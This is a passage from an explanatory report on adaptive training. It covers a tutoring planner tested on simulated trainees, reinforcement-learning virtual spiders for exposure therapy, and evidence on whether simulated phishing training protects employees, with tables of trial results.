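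Chen and colleagues tested PACE on 40 simulated trainees, language models that played people with preset abilities and rates of learning and forgetting. They compared it with rotating through the types of incident and with always choosing calls that target the weakest skills. The table gives the percentage of skills mastered after 10 and 50 sessions.

| Simulated trainee | Rotation | Weakest skills first | PACE |
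|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 42 → 66 | 57 → 57 | 72 → 95 |
| Moderate learner | 34 → 55 | 50 → 48 | 68 → 92 |
| Struggling learner | 30 → 50 | 37 → 36 | 56 → 87 |
| Quick forgetter | 47 → 51 | 55 → 53 | 71 → 91 |

After 10 sessions, drilling the weakest skills was ahead of rotation for all four types of trainee, but by session 50 it had fallen behind for three of them. This was probably because other skills faded while the trainee worked on the weakest ones. Some weak skills may also have depended on others that the trainee had not yet learned.

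PACE's own lead is less certain to carry over to people, because the simulated trainees learn and forget much as PACE assumes. When the researchers ran it on 923 records from real training classes, its choices matched the trainers' in 95% of cases. Trainers would probably accept its advice, but the agreement doesn't show that trainees learn more from it. PACE more clearly saves time. Chen and colleagues estimate that it cuts the time to review a call and plan the next step from almost 12 minutes to 34 seconds, which matters when one trainer has about a dozen trainees.

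### What a sparring partner has to control

Herrmann, whose comparison with boxing appeared at the start, defines an AI sparring partner as one that both cooperates and competes, at a level that neither overwhelms nor bores the trainee. Trainees should also be able to feel that they are getting better, or are already better than the AI. The definition comes from a literature search, not an experiment, and the search found only 16 papers that discuss the idea in any depth. The definition is useful because it identifies three things a designer has to control: difficulty, visible cooperation and the trainee's sense of progress.

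X-Ray Tutor sets the level separately for each object, while in Nashville the trainers set it by hand. Both methods require knowing what the trainee can nearly do, which an overall score doesn't show. When Chen and colleagues had PACE track only types of incident rather than individual skills, the fast learners mastered 68% of the skills instead of 95%. A trainee can be good at ordinary choking calls and still not know how to handle complications.

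Trainees need to see that an opponent is trying to help them, because one who is can feel just like one who isn't. The first Nashville reports were accurate and meant to help, but they listed failures and gave trainees little sign of that purpose. The photograph that X-Ray Tutor offers after a missed bomb makes the purpose clearer by giving the screener something to look for next time. Showing trainees that the practice is meant to help matters even more when it deliberately frightens them, as in exposure therapy.

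The sense of progress is the hardest of the three to get right. An adaptive program raises the difficulty as the trainee improves, so the trainee may keep failing about as often as before and feel stuck. Easy practice, as Bjork's work would predict, feels like progress but teaches little. An operator can address both problems by testing people every few weeks on new items of constant difficulty and showing them the results. It would also help to show screeners a bag they got wrong in their first week.

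Herrmann suggests agreeing on a benchmark that marks the end of training, such as being able to answer every question the partner asks. A call-taker who reached it could stop using the simulator. Screeners practise for as long as they hold the job, so their benchmark would be a level to maintain, with less practice for those who stay above it.

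## Exposure therapy in which a machine learns what frightens each patient

In exposure therapy, a therapist frightens patients on purpose, with their agreement. People with a phobia usually avoid what they fear, so they rarely learn that they could cope with it. The therapist has them face it repeatedly in a safe place and stay there. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, therapist and patient first draw up a fear hierarchy, a list of feared situations from the mildest to the worst. For Ruth, an invented patient who is afraid of spiders, a photograph of a spider might come near the bottom and a spider walking over her hand at the top.

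Psychiatric Times reports that most therapists start with the milder items, although some have used flooding, which starts with the worst. Ruth needs to feel some fear in a session, or she will have nothing to overcome. If the session terrifies her, she may walk out and not come back. A therapist therefore aims for a level of fear she can stand and raises it over time.

Virtual reality lets the therapist adjust the spider a patient sees, but someone still has to choose each spider, and the same spider may alarm one patient and hardly bother another.

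### A spider with six adjustable features

*Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) describes a program that takes over this choice. The therapist would set a level of fear between 0 and 10, and the program looks for a spider that produces it. The spider can stand, walk or jump. It can move a little, moderately or a lot, and stay far away, at a middle distance or very close. It can be small, medium or large, and grey, red or black, with or without hair. These options give 486 different spiders. The features come from a survey in which 194 people with a fear of spiders rated what frightened them.

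The program repeats these steps every 20 seconds:

1. Read the skin conductance of the person's left palm, which rises with sweating.
2. Convert the reading to a fear level. Zero is the person's lowest reading in a calm virtual landscape, and 10 is 20 microsiemens, about the top of the usual human range.
3. Calculate a reward from the distance between this level and the target.
4. Use the reward to update a table that estimates how well each possible change to each spider will pay off.
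5. Change one feature by one step, usually the change with the best estimate, but occasionally a random one so that the program keeps exploring.

This method, called Q-learning, is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. It only records which changes brought this person closer to the target, so it needs no theory of why people fear spiders.

### Rewarding a target instead of a maximum

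The formula for the reward appears in the same researchers' earlier paper, *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)* (2021), which tested the idea on 100 simulated patients. On a scale from 0 to 10, with a target of 3 or 7, it works out as:

reward ≈ (2e^(−*d*²/50) − 1.375) / 0.625

Here *d* is the distance between the measured fear and the target. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical alternative that simply rewards fear.

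| Measured fear | Reward, target 3 | Reward, target 7 | Reward for maximum fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | −1.00 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 9 | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.47 | 1.0 |

Suppose Ruth's fear is at 6 and her therapist has set a target of 7. A larger spider would raise it to 7, and a jumping one would raise it to 9. A program rewarded for reaching the target calculates an expected reward of 1.00 for the larger spider and 0.75 for the jump, so it enlarges the spider. A program rewarded for maximum fear makes the spider jump, then searches for changes that would frighten her even more.

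The target formula treats too much anxiety and too little as equally bad. With a target of 7, raising Ruth's anxiety to 10 earns the same 0.47 as leaving it at 4, though few therapists would call those results equally good. A reward that dropped faster above the target would suit patients better. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues instead rely on a separate rule that ends the session if someone reaches maximum anxiety. The formula also accepts a target of 10, in which case more fear always earns a higher reward. Whoever sets the target can therefore turn the treatment into a search for the greatest fear without changing the rest of the program.

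### The test on 22 people

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues tried the program on 11 men and 11 women aged 18 to 35. They excluded anyone with a spider phobia because they were not qualified therapists and did not want to cause harm. Each participant had one session with the learning program and one with a set of fixed rules adapted from an earlier system, in either order. Each session lasted 280 seconds, with a target of 3 in the first half and 7 in the second. Participants rated their distress throughout.

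| | Learning program | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| People whose skin conductance was higher in the second half | 22 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| People whose own ratings were higher in the second half | 19 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Typical miss at target 3, by skin conductance | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Typical miss at target 7, by skin conductance | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Typical miss at target 7, by own ratings | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |

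The two methods did about equally well at the low target, and the learning program did better at the high one. It still fell short of the high target, since average skin conductance in the second half rose only from about 4 to 6. Nineteen of the 22 participants found the learning program's spider more stressful than the other method's.

But the comparison may favor the learning program. Under the paper's thresholds, the fixed rules produce a jumping or very close spider only when fear is more than 7 points below the target, and a large or black one only when it is more than 8 points below. Neither can happen with a target of 7 on a scale that starts at 0. However, the paper also gives an example in which the rules produce a jumping spider, so they may have worked differently in practice. A fairer test would let both methods produce the most frightening spiders.

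The researchers also identified the spider that had frightened each person most, and sorted these spiders into eight groups. Four people reacted most to small, hairless spiders that jumped and moved a lot, and another four to large, hairy ones that came very close. Such differences are the main argument for learning about each patient separately. But a session could fit only about 14 spiders, and a single high reading could have had a cause other than the spider, so these results can't be relied on as profiles.

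Skin conductance is an uncertain guide to fear because it also rises with amusement and excitement, and 17 participants found the learning program's spider more exciting. The top of the scale is also a guess. If Ruth's skin reacts weakly, she could be terrified at a reading of 5, and a program aiming for 7 would keep looking for a more frightening spider.

### Reading fear from the brain

*VRSpi* (Wriessnegger, Kiatthaveephong and colleagues, 2026), from Graz University of Technology, describes a program that learns each person's physical signs of fear rather than which spider causes it. The 21 participants were healthy and had no diagnosed phobia, although seven scored high on a questionnaire about fear of spiders.

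Each participant first spent 90 seconds in a plain virtual room and 90 seconds in a dirty cellar with 205 large spiders. The program used heart rate and the difference in brain activity between the left and right sides of the forehead, recorded in both settings, to learn to tell the person's calm state from their frightened one. The participant then went through ten rounds of about 30 seconds each. The spiders increased in number and size over five steps, which were the same for everyone and started with a few small spiders. When the signals matched the person's calm state, the program added more and bigger spiders. When they matched the frightened state, it removed the last ones added, and when they were in between, it changed nothing.

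Brain activity shifted towards the right side at the higher levels, which fits earlier research on fear. Heart rate did not differ significantly between any two levels, although the university's press release, TU Graz (2026), quotes Wriessnegger as saying that brain waves and heart rate give "reliable indications" of stress. In a later analysis, the left-right difference alone distinguished low levels from high ones about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for answering "low" every time. A fuller set of brain signals reached 88%, but the researchers have not yet used it to control the spiders.

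The two training scenes also differed in their walls and lighting, so the program may have learned partly to recognise the cellar. Context can be useful if designers include it deliberately. In *Regression-Based Approach to Anxiety Estimation of Spider Phobics During Behavioural Avoidance Tasks* (2025), anxiety estimates were most accurate when they combined body signals with data about what the person was doing.

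Wriessnegger and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. No comparison group used a ladder that ignored the signals, so they can't say what the adaptation contributed.

### Why the right level of fear is not yet a cure

Neither study measured whether anyone became less afraid of spiders. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues expect their program to treat phobias at least as well as the fixed rules, because it controlled anxiety better. That inference depends on how exposure therapy works, which is disputed.

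According to an older theory, treatment succeeds when fear first rises and then subsides, both during a session and from one session to the next. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* reports that these changes don't reliably predict who gets better. According to a newer theory, described in *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes*, patients learn from the gap between what they expected and what happened. The prediction has to be one that events can disprove. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* explains that an exercise can test "I will get a heart attack and die" but isn't meant to test "I will be very anxious".

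Ruth might be sure that she will faint if a spider jumps near her. If she stood beside a jumping spider for five minutes without fainting, she would learn that she was wrong, whatever her skin conductance. A program rewarded for a fear level of 7 gets the same reward whether or not she learns this. It could instead be rewarded for how much her own estimate of the risk drops, although a virtual spider can't test every prediction, such as what a bite would do to her.

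The target also keeps Ruth's fear high as she improves. If she gets used to a spider and her fear drops from 7 to 4, the reward drops too, and the program replaces the spider with a more frightening one. Her readings could stay near 7 for the whole treatment while she steadily got better. Only the record of spiders would show her improvement, because it would take increasingly frightening ones to keep her at 7. A therapist could show her this record, and should lower the target or end the session when she has done enough.

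### What trials have found and what is missing

The evidence for virtual-reality exposure in general is much better. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Chang, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 randomised trials with 1,649 patients. The therapy reduced phobia symptoms by 0.98 standard deviations compared with the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.37), a large effect. It also increased patients' willingness to approach what they feared by 0.62 standard deviations (0.11 to 1.12). Many of the control groups were on a waiting list, which is a low standard to beat.

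Some of these trials used no therapist. One randomised 100 people with a fear of heights to an automated program or usual care, and another tested a phone app on 126 people with various phobias. Miloff, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Single-session gamified virtual reality exposure therapy for spider phobia*, planned a harder test, comparing an automated game with up to three hours of therapist-led exposure to real spiders. Both treatments reduced fear considerably among the 100 patients. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* calls them equally effective, while Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive and Adaptive Virtual Exposure Framework for Spider Fear*, say exposure to real spiders was more effective a week after treatment.

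Software can therefore already help without learning about each patient, so a learning program has to do better to justify its sensors. The closest evidence comes from Mohamed and colleagues' own system, which follows fixed rules and offers a relaxation mode when the body shows too much stress. Over seven sessions, the average heart rate of 55 people who said they feared spiders fell by 16.7%. But the study had no control group, so people may just have got used to the headset.

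A proper trial of the learning program would recruit people with a diagnosed spider phobia and randomly assign them to the program or a comparison treatment. The best comparison would be the same virtual spiders for the same length of time, in an order the program had chosen for another patient. Any difference between the groups would then come from fitting the spiders to the patient. The main outcome should be how close people can get to a real spider weeks later, judged by someone who doesn't know which treatment they had. *Effects of the histone deacetylase inhibitor valproic acid*, a drug trial in spider phobia, used a test of this kind, scored from 0 to 12. The researchers should also count dropouts, because a treatment can look better than it is if it causes the most frightened patients to leave. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues plan to work with therapists first, then run clinical trials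 and apply for certification.

### The same software without a clinic

A clinic surrounds the program with four safeguards: diagnosis, informed consent, a therapist who can stop the session, and confidentiality.

Diagnosis establishes that Ruth has a phobia that exposure can treat, rather than, for example, memories of an attack that the session might revive. Informed consent means she knows the program will look for what frightens her and why. She agrees to be frightened but not deceived, which avoids the problem with Nora's wage offer.

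The therapist matters most when the sensors are wrong. If Ruth shuts her eyes, her readings may drop, and the program will respond to her apparent calm by showing her a more frightening spider. A therapist would see that she had stopped looking. Wriessnegger and colleagues suggest that intense fear can slow the heart as a person freezes, so a low heart rate could mislead a program in the same way. They recommend cautious thresholds, rules that therapists can understand, and a way for therapists to overrule the program. Ruth should also be able to stop it herself without having to convince anyone.

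Confidentiality covers the weakness record, which in her case lists the sights that frighten her most and how her body reacts to them.

Such software could be useful outside clinics. Fewer than 8% of people with specific phobias seek treatment, according to *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual Therapist Character Types*, partly because there are too few therapists. Researchers have already built phone-based versions, such as the game for people afraid of cats in Khaleghi, Narimani and colleagues' *A Smartphone-Gamified Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy Augmented With Biofeedback for Ailurophobia* (2024).

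If a company sold the spider program as a game or a wellness app, the user could still take off the headset, and the automatic stop could still work. But it is unclear who would check that a buyer had a simple phobia or notice that she had shut her eyes. It is also unclear whether agreeing to the terms of use would count as informed consent, and what would stop the company from selling the record. The answers may depend on whether the law counts the product as medical, a distinction that also matters under the EU's rules on manipulation.

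The company would also choose what the program is rewarded for. A horror game could set the target at 10, and its players might enjoy that. An app that earned money from subscriptions could reward the program for the minutes people spend in it, so curing a user would reduce the reward. To keep some of the clinic's protection, a seller could screen buyers with a questionnaire, let users choose the target up to a fixed limit, store the readings only on the headset, and offer a call with a therapist to anyone who stops a session in distress.

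## Does simulated phishing protect the staff it catches?

Researchers have tested simulated phishing on tens of thousands of people at work, far more than have tried an adaptive spider. The results matter to employers. US health authorities, for example, advise medium and large healthcare organisations to run a simulated campaign every month. In the best trials, catching staff with fake messages made them slightly more careful at most, and in one large trial it made them less careful.

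### From the message to the manager

Suppose Nora's employer buys a standard simulated phishing service. She gets an email, apparently from human resources, about a new vacation policy. The IT department has set its mail filter to let the message through. If she clicks the link, the service records a failure and opens a page saying that the email was a test. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a typical page in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, with instructions to look for spelling mistakes and an unusual tone, hover over links, and verify them with a reputable source. A button at the bottom lets her confirm that she has read the page, but she can close it at any time. If she deletes the email instead, she usually never learns that it was a test.

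The service also records how long she kept the page open and whether she pressed the button. Her managers might see her name, or only the percentage of staff who clicked. UC San Diego Health, the hospital system that Ho and colleagues studied, assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. In another trial, a Swiss company emailed some of its staff the morning after they failed, copying in their manager, and a second failure led to compulsory training.

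### Two large trials

To test whether the teaching page helps, researchers need a similar group of employees who get the same fake emails but never see the page. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) included such a group. Over 15 months, a large company working with these ETH Zurich researchers sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half saw a teaching page if they typed in a password or let an attachment run its hidden program. The page explained the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, all optional.

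The half with the teaching page clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times, out of about 59,000 emails each, or roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The gap was wider for the more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 against 2,155). In the half with the page, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

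Ho and colleagues ran a similar trial with 19,789 employees in 2023, sending one fake email a month for eight months. They randomly divided the staff into five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four, people who clicked saw either a page of text or a question-and-answer exercise, either generic or based on the email that had just fooled them. The researchers also varied the order of the fake emails within every group, so that no group got an easier set.

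The four trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or about 9.5% less often in relative terms. UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gives the reduction as 2%, meaning percentage points. The table shows five of the ten lures.

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
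|---|---|---|
| Hackers have stolen your password | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Reset your suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Speeding ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The 1.7 points are an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who never saw a teaching page because they had never clicked. The effect on those who did see one may have been larger. But training only the people who click limits the average benefit across the whole staff. In a typical test, about one person in ten clicked, so the other nine received no training. Many of them needed it too, because 56% of the staff clicked at least once in eight months, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven lures fell for the eighth.

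When people did reach a teaching page, more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. They completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so boredom from repetition doesn't explain the low completion rate. The compulsory annual security course did no better, since staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

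Other workplace studies point the same way. Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, found that many employees did not read the training, and that many clicked either every link or none across three rounds. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training does not work.

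### A lesson or a reminder

If people close the page within seconds, its tips can't explain even a small improvement. Perhaps people are more careful for a while because they have just been caught. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the training content from the effect of being reminded about phishing. The Swiss company randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups and sent them three fake emails over six weeks. The table compares four of these groups and counts only people who entered their login details at least once.

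| What followed a failure | People who failed | Failed twice | Failed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Teaching page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Notice and teaching page the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0% |
| Warning email the next day, no lesson at first | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email worked at least as well as the immediate lesson, although it taught nothing about phishing. The researchers concluded that training works as a reminder. However, the numbers are small, and the immediate lesson's advantage over doing nothing comes mainly from the last column, where the percentages represent one person and ten people. The warning also did more than remind people, since it threatened compulsory training and went to their manager too. In the next-day group, supervisors had to make sure that people finished their training within a week. The two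 groups with the fewest second failures were therefore the two in which the boss was involved, and some people in them may have been more worried about their boss than about phishing.

Interviews support the idea that the lesson itself adds little. Of the 25 employees who agreed to talk, 20 had failed at least two of the three tests. Almost all of those 20 had skipped the content of the teaching page, and the few who had read it said they already knew the rules. They blamed work pressure and the number of emails. The page teaches a skill, but most of these employees were making an error out of habit, as Nora did with shared-document notices.

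If the reminder fades, that could also partly explain why the two large trials had different results. The San Diego staff got a test about once a month and improved slightly. The staff in the 15-month trial got eight tests, often with longer gaps between them, so any extra caution may have worn off before the next one. But fading can't explain why the group with the teaching page did worse than the group without it.

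The first ETH trial also tested warnings shown with the email itself. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each fake message, a third saw a detailed one, and the rest saw none. Those with no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. This effect is far larger than any teaching page has produced, but it probably overstates the benefit, because the company put the warnings only on its own fake emails. Some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, warnings would also appear on genuine messages, and people might start to ignore them.

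An employer can also send the lesson to everyone. University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) describes three experiments in which thousands of students got fake phishing emails. Explaining the test to all of them afterwards worked better than teaching only those who had clicked, and the benefit lasted for months. The participants were not employees, and KnowBe4 supplied the software and some of the funding. But phishing simulation products usually teach only the people who click, so the result is harder to dismiss as advertising.

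### Why one click predicts another

Most employers have no control group, only a log of who clicked and when. Comparing trained staff with untrained staff can mislead, because only those who click get the training. In a hypothetical office, half the staff click on 20% of fake emails and the other half on 5%, and neither rate ever changes. After one test, four-fifths of those who clicked belong to the first half, so 17% of those who clicked will click next time, compared with about 12% of those who didn't. The training appears to have made people more likely to click, although it had no effect.

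*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses 192,840 records from 17 simulated phishing campaigns covering 19,341 staff at an American university. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. The researchers wanted to know how much of this gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs and habits, and how much came from clicking on the previous email and the teaching page that followed.

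Comparing each person only with their own record doesn't work when the record is short. If someone clicks on only one of ten test emails, they can't have clicked on any that came after it, so the click seems to have made them more careful. This method suggested that failing a test lowered the chance of failing the next by 8.8 percentage points, a result Hydari and colleagues reject as a statistical artefact.

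They used two corrections instead. The first adjusts for a person's changing history by giving extra weight to people whose latest result was surprising given their earlier record, such as those who clicked after a long run of caution. This makes the histories of those who clicked and those who didn't similar on average. The second adjusts for lasting differences between people, using clues such as whether a person clicked on the first email. The table shows how each correction changes the estimated effect of the last failure.

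| Correction | Extra chance of clicking on the next email |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Changing history only | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

The two corrections together remove less of the gap than one does because the 1.4-point estimate also allows each person their own hidden level of proneness, which standard software can't combine with the weights. The 7.1-point estimate relies on the visible clues alone, so it misses some lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 7.1 as their main estimate but also as a likely upper limit, with 1.4 as a cautious lower one. The true figure may well be nearer the bottom of the range, given how much of the original gap disappeared once the model allowed for hidden differences.

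We can't tell from the range whether teaching pages do harm. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the estimate combines the effects of the click and the page, and people might have clicked even more without the page. The range does suggest that repeat clickers are mostly people who were already prone to click. Sending them the same page again is unlikely to make them less so. Someone who has to open invoices from strangers all day might benefit more from a different way of receiving them.

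Clicking on one simulated phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next, especially when the two were similar. Hydari and colleagues coded each lure for five features, such as urgency, authority and the prospect of money. A click on one lure raised the chance of a click on the next by about 4 percentage points when the two shared none of these features, and by about 11 when they had the same set. People seem to have particular weak points rather than a general weakness for phishing, and a system that adapts to each person can work only if they do.

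The effect of a click also depended on the teaching page that followed. After a page with none of the design features the researchers coded, a click raised the chance of the next click by 6.2 points. If the page dealt with the emotion or mental shortcut that led people to fall for the email, the increase was only 1.3 points. If it also urged people to report suspicious messages, the increase was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pointing out the clues on a picture of the email, a common design, made the increase slightly larger. In Ho and colleagues' trial, a page of that sort, with the clues highlighted in red, did about as well as the others.

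An employer could reasonably try the two helpful features, which would cost almost nothing. But the university didn't assign pages at random. Each of the 17 fake emails had its own page, and pages about emotions followed only lures that aroused curiosity. People who clicked on those lures were less likely to click again, whatever page they saw. The statistical model is meant to separate the effect of the page from that of the lure, but 17 pairs is little data for doing so.

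### Overconfidence after a harmless failure

When Nora clicks on a fake invoice, nothing bad happens. She sees a friendly page, closes it and goes back to work. She could conclude that clicking is safe, or that her employer will catch whatever she misses.

Some employees take simulated phishing as a sign that their company is protecting them. After the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete replies. Of those who remembered the teaching page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some people interviewed later had mistaken the page for a security feature that had blocked a real attack. One, who had failed two of the three tests, believed that no real phishing email had ever reached them at work. Another said they had been "actually 100% sure" that two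 of the test emails were bad, but had opened them anyway.

In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who spent at least 20 seconds on the teaching page were more likely to click again than people who left within ten. The increases were 8.0 and 6.9 points. Hydari and colleagues see this as a sign that harmless failure emboldens people, but people who find such emails confusing may equally be the ones who spend longer on the explanation. In the San Diego trial, each extra page of text that someone had read to the end was similarly associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. This result has a similar weakness, because only people who click often get the chance to finish several pages.

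The first ETH trial is the strongest reason to take overconfidence seriously. It assigned people at random, which rules out differences between them as the cause of the extra failures, so something about seeing the page led to those failures. A false sense of security is the most plausible explanation so far, though the trial did not test it directly. An employer could test it by giving the usual page to half of those who click and giving the other half a page that explains what a real attacker would have done with their password. The university's security team favoured stiffer penalties for persistent clickers, which might also reduce overconfidence but would add to the distress that the next section describes.

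### The results in favour of training

The most encouraging figure from San Diego concerns the question-and-answer exercises. People who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had been offered one and hadn't finished it. For someone who would otherwise click on 10% of fake emails, that means clicking on about 8%. But this comparison is between people in the trained groups, who chose for themselves whether to finish, and doesn't use the trial's control group.

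Ho and colleagues give a reason to think that the exercise taught people something. If finishers clicked less only because conscientious people are more likely to finish training, those who finished the pages of text should have clicked less too, and they didn't. This argument is sensible but not decisive, because the exercise was harder to finish. People had to answer every question, whereas they could finish a page of text by scrolling down and pressing a button. They completed between 16% and 24% of the exercises, compared with 24% to 33% of the text pages, so those who finished the exercise may have been unusually careful. A trial could settle this by giving a random group time at work to complete the exercise.

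In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to take a short course before going back to work. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% of emails in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

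The study had no untrained control group, so the fall could have other causes. Staff may have learned to recognise the company's tests. The lures also varied widely, from two that nobody fell for to a fake notice from a work-tracking program that caught 36% of recipients. Only two of the 30 groups of employees got that notice. If both got it in the same month, it would have raised that month's overall rate by about 2 points, nearly half the size of the year's improvement. Tóth and colleagues report that lures of every emotional type became less effective at a similar rate, which makes it less likely that the chance timing of easy and hard lures explains the whole fall.

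They also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, and credit the immediate feedback. Luck alone would produce a similar figure. If each person had a 5% chance of falling for each email, and nobody learned from failing, about 79% of those who fell for at least one of ten emails would fall for only one.

New employees provide better evidence. They made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. The gap may mean that training or experience with the tests helps, but newcomers also don't yet know what a normal message from human resources looks like, and they would learn that within a few months without any tests.

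*Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, a larger study covering almost 3 million fake emails at six institutions, also shows improvement over time. The median click rate was 25.1% for the first five campaigns at an institution and 13.4% for those after the tenth. This study also had no untrained group, and most of the later campaigns took place in later years, when everyone had heard more about phishing.

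*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports a more convincing success, from a field experiment with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Giving staff information about phishing made them substantially less likely to give away their password later, and so did letting them experience a simulated attack. Doing both was no better than doing one. This fits the idea that both work as reminders, since a second reminder adds little soon after the first. It also means that the ministry could have got much the same protection from information alone, without deceiving anyone.

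How long any protection lasts is less certain. The news site Cybersecurity Dive reviewed more than a dozen studies. In one, people were still better at spotting fakes four months after training, but not after six. The site also cites a Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies, which found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but barely changes behaviour. A company that tests its training with a quiz will therefore tend to overestimate its effect on what staff do.

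Compulsory training has not helped the people who fail most often. In a hospital study described by Cybersecurity Dive, people who had clicked on at least five fake emails had to take a course, but they remained more likely to click than their colleagues. Lain and colleagues' follow-up also found no benefit from compulsory training after a second failure, although few people failed twice, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

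### What a click rate measures

In San Diego, the choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. Overall, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the email about a suspended account and 30.8% on the one about vacation, a difference of 29 points, while training made a difference of 1.7 points. Only 7.6% clicked on the email about enrolling for benefits, though its topic was similar to vacation. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the account email in June could therefore report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing.

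For the same reason, comparing companies by their click rates means little. Tóth and colleagues compare their final click rate of 4.2% with an industry average of 4.1% from KnowBe4, but the comparison is valid only if the lures were equally hard to spot.

A system that scores a point per click, like Nora's first one, would soon find the vacation email and keep sending others like it. Suppose each such email has a 31% chance of catching each employee, independently of the others. After eight emails, about 95% of the staff would have clicked at least once. Eight emails as weak as the one about the suspended account would catch about 14%. Real people differ in how prone they are to clicking, so a real office wouldn't reach 95% so quickly. But a system that also learned each person's weak points could make up some of the difference. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) found that employees of an Israeli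 financial firm were more likely to engage with fake emails that used personalised wording. Language models now make such wording easy to produce, as the next section explains.

A system rewarded for lowering the click rate has the opposite problem, because it could succeed by sending less convincing lures. In both cases, the click rate depends on how convincing the system or its operator chooses to make the lures, but the employee gets the credit or the blame.

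Adaptive tests avoid this problem by estimating the difficulty of each question before judging anyone's answers, and employers could do something similar. The Phish Scale, developed by NIST, the US standards agency, rates how hard a lure is to spot, based on how closely it resembles the recipient's everyday mail and how many clues give it away. Rozema and Davis (2025) found in *Does Phishing Training Work?* that lures rated harder to spot drew more clicks. An employer can also measure difficulty directly by sending each lure to a random group of staff who have not yet had the training, then comparing other employees' results with theirs.

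An employee's response to a lure reveals little about that person, even when the lure's difficulty is known. By the formula for information in a test answer, one vacation email reveals as much about a typical employee as roughly twelve emails about a suspended account. An employee who avoids a year of easy lures may be careful or may never have faced a hard one. A click on a convincing vacation email may show only that the person reads messages from human resources, which is part of the job.

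A click is also only a step towards the harm that the employer fears. In the first ETH trial, at least a quarter of clicks went no further, and some people open a suspicious page to check whether it is genuine. Hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site protect people after they have clicked. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers might get more for their money from these tools.

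Counting reports better measures how well the whole organisation can defend itself. Lain and colleagues estimate from the speed of reports in the first ETH trial that if a phishing email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, the first probably within five minutes. The IT department could then remove the email before most people had opened it. But the number of reports also depends on the lure. Employees reported one of the eight fake emails 2,538 times and another only 832 times.

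Counting how often staff click on or report fake emails doesn't measure how they treat genuine ones. Nora could avoid every fake invoice by never opening an invoice. The ETH researchers checked the reports that staff sent in and found that about two-thirds concerned malicious or simulated emails. But neither they nor Ho and colleagues counted the genuine messages that employees ignored or deleted, so nobody knows whether the small improvement in San Diego came from better judgment or from more suspicion of everything.

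## What simulated phishing costs staff, and what changes when AI writes a lure for each person

Simulated phishing did so little good in the best trials that even modest harm to staff could outweigh the benefit. A typical test takes a few seconds and may cause some embarrassment. The false wage offer sent to Nora could do more harm, because it promises something she badly needs. Several real employers have sent staff similar messages and later apologised.

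### False bonuses, a false holiday and a false case of Ebola

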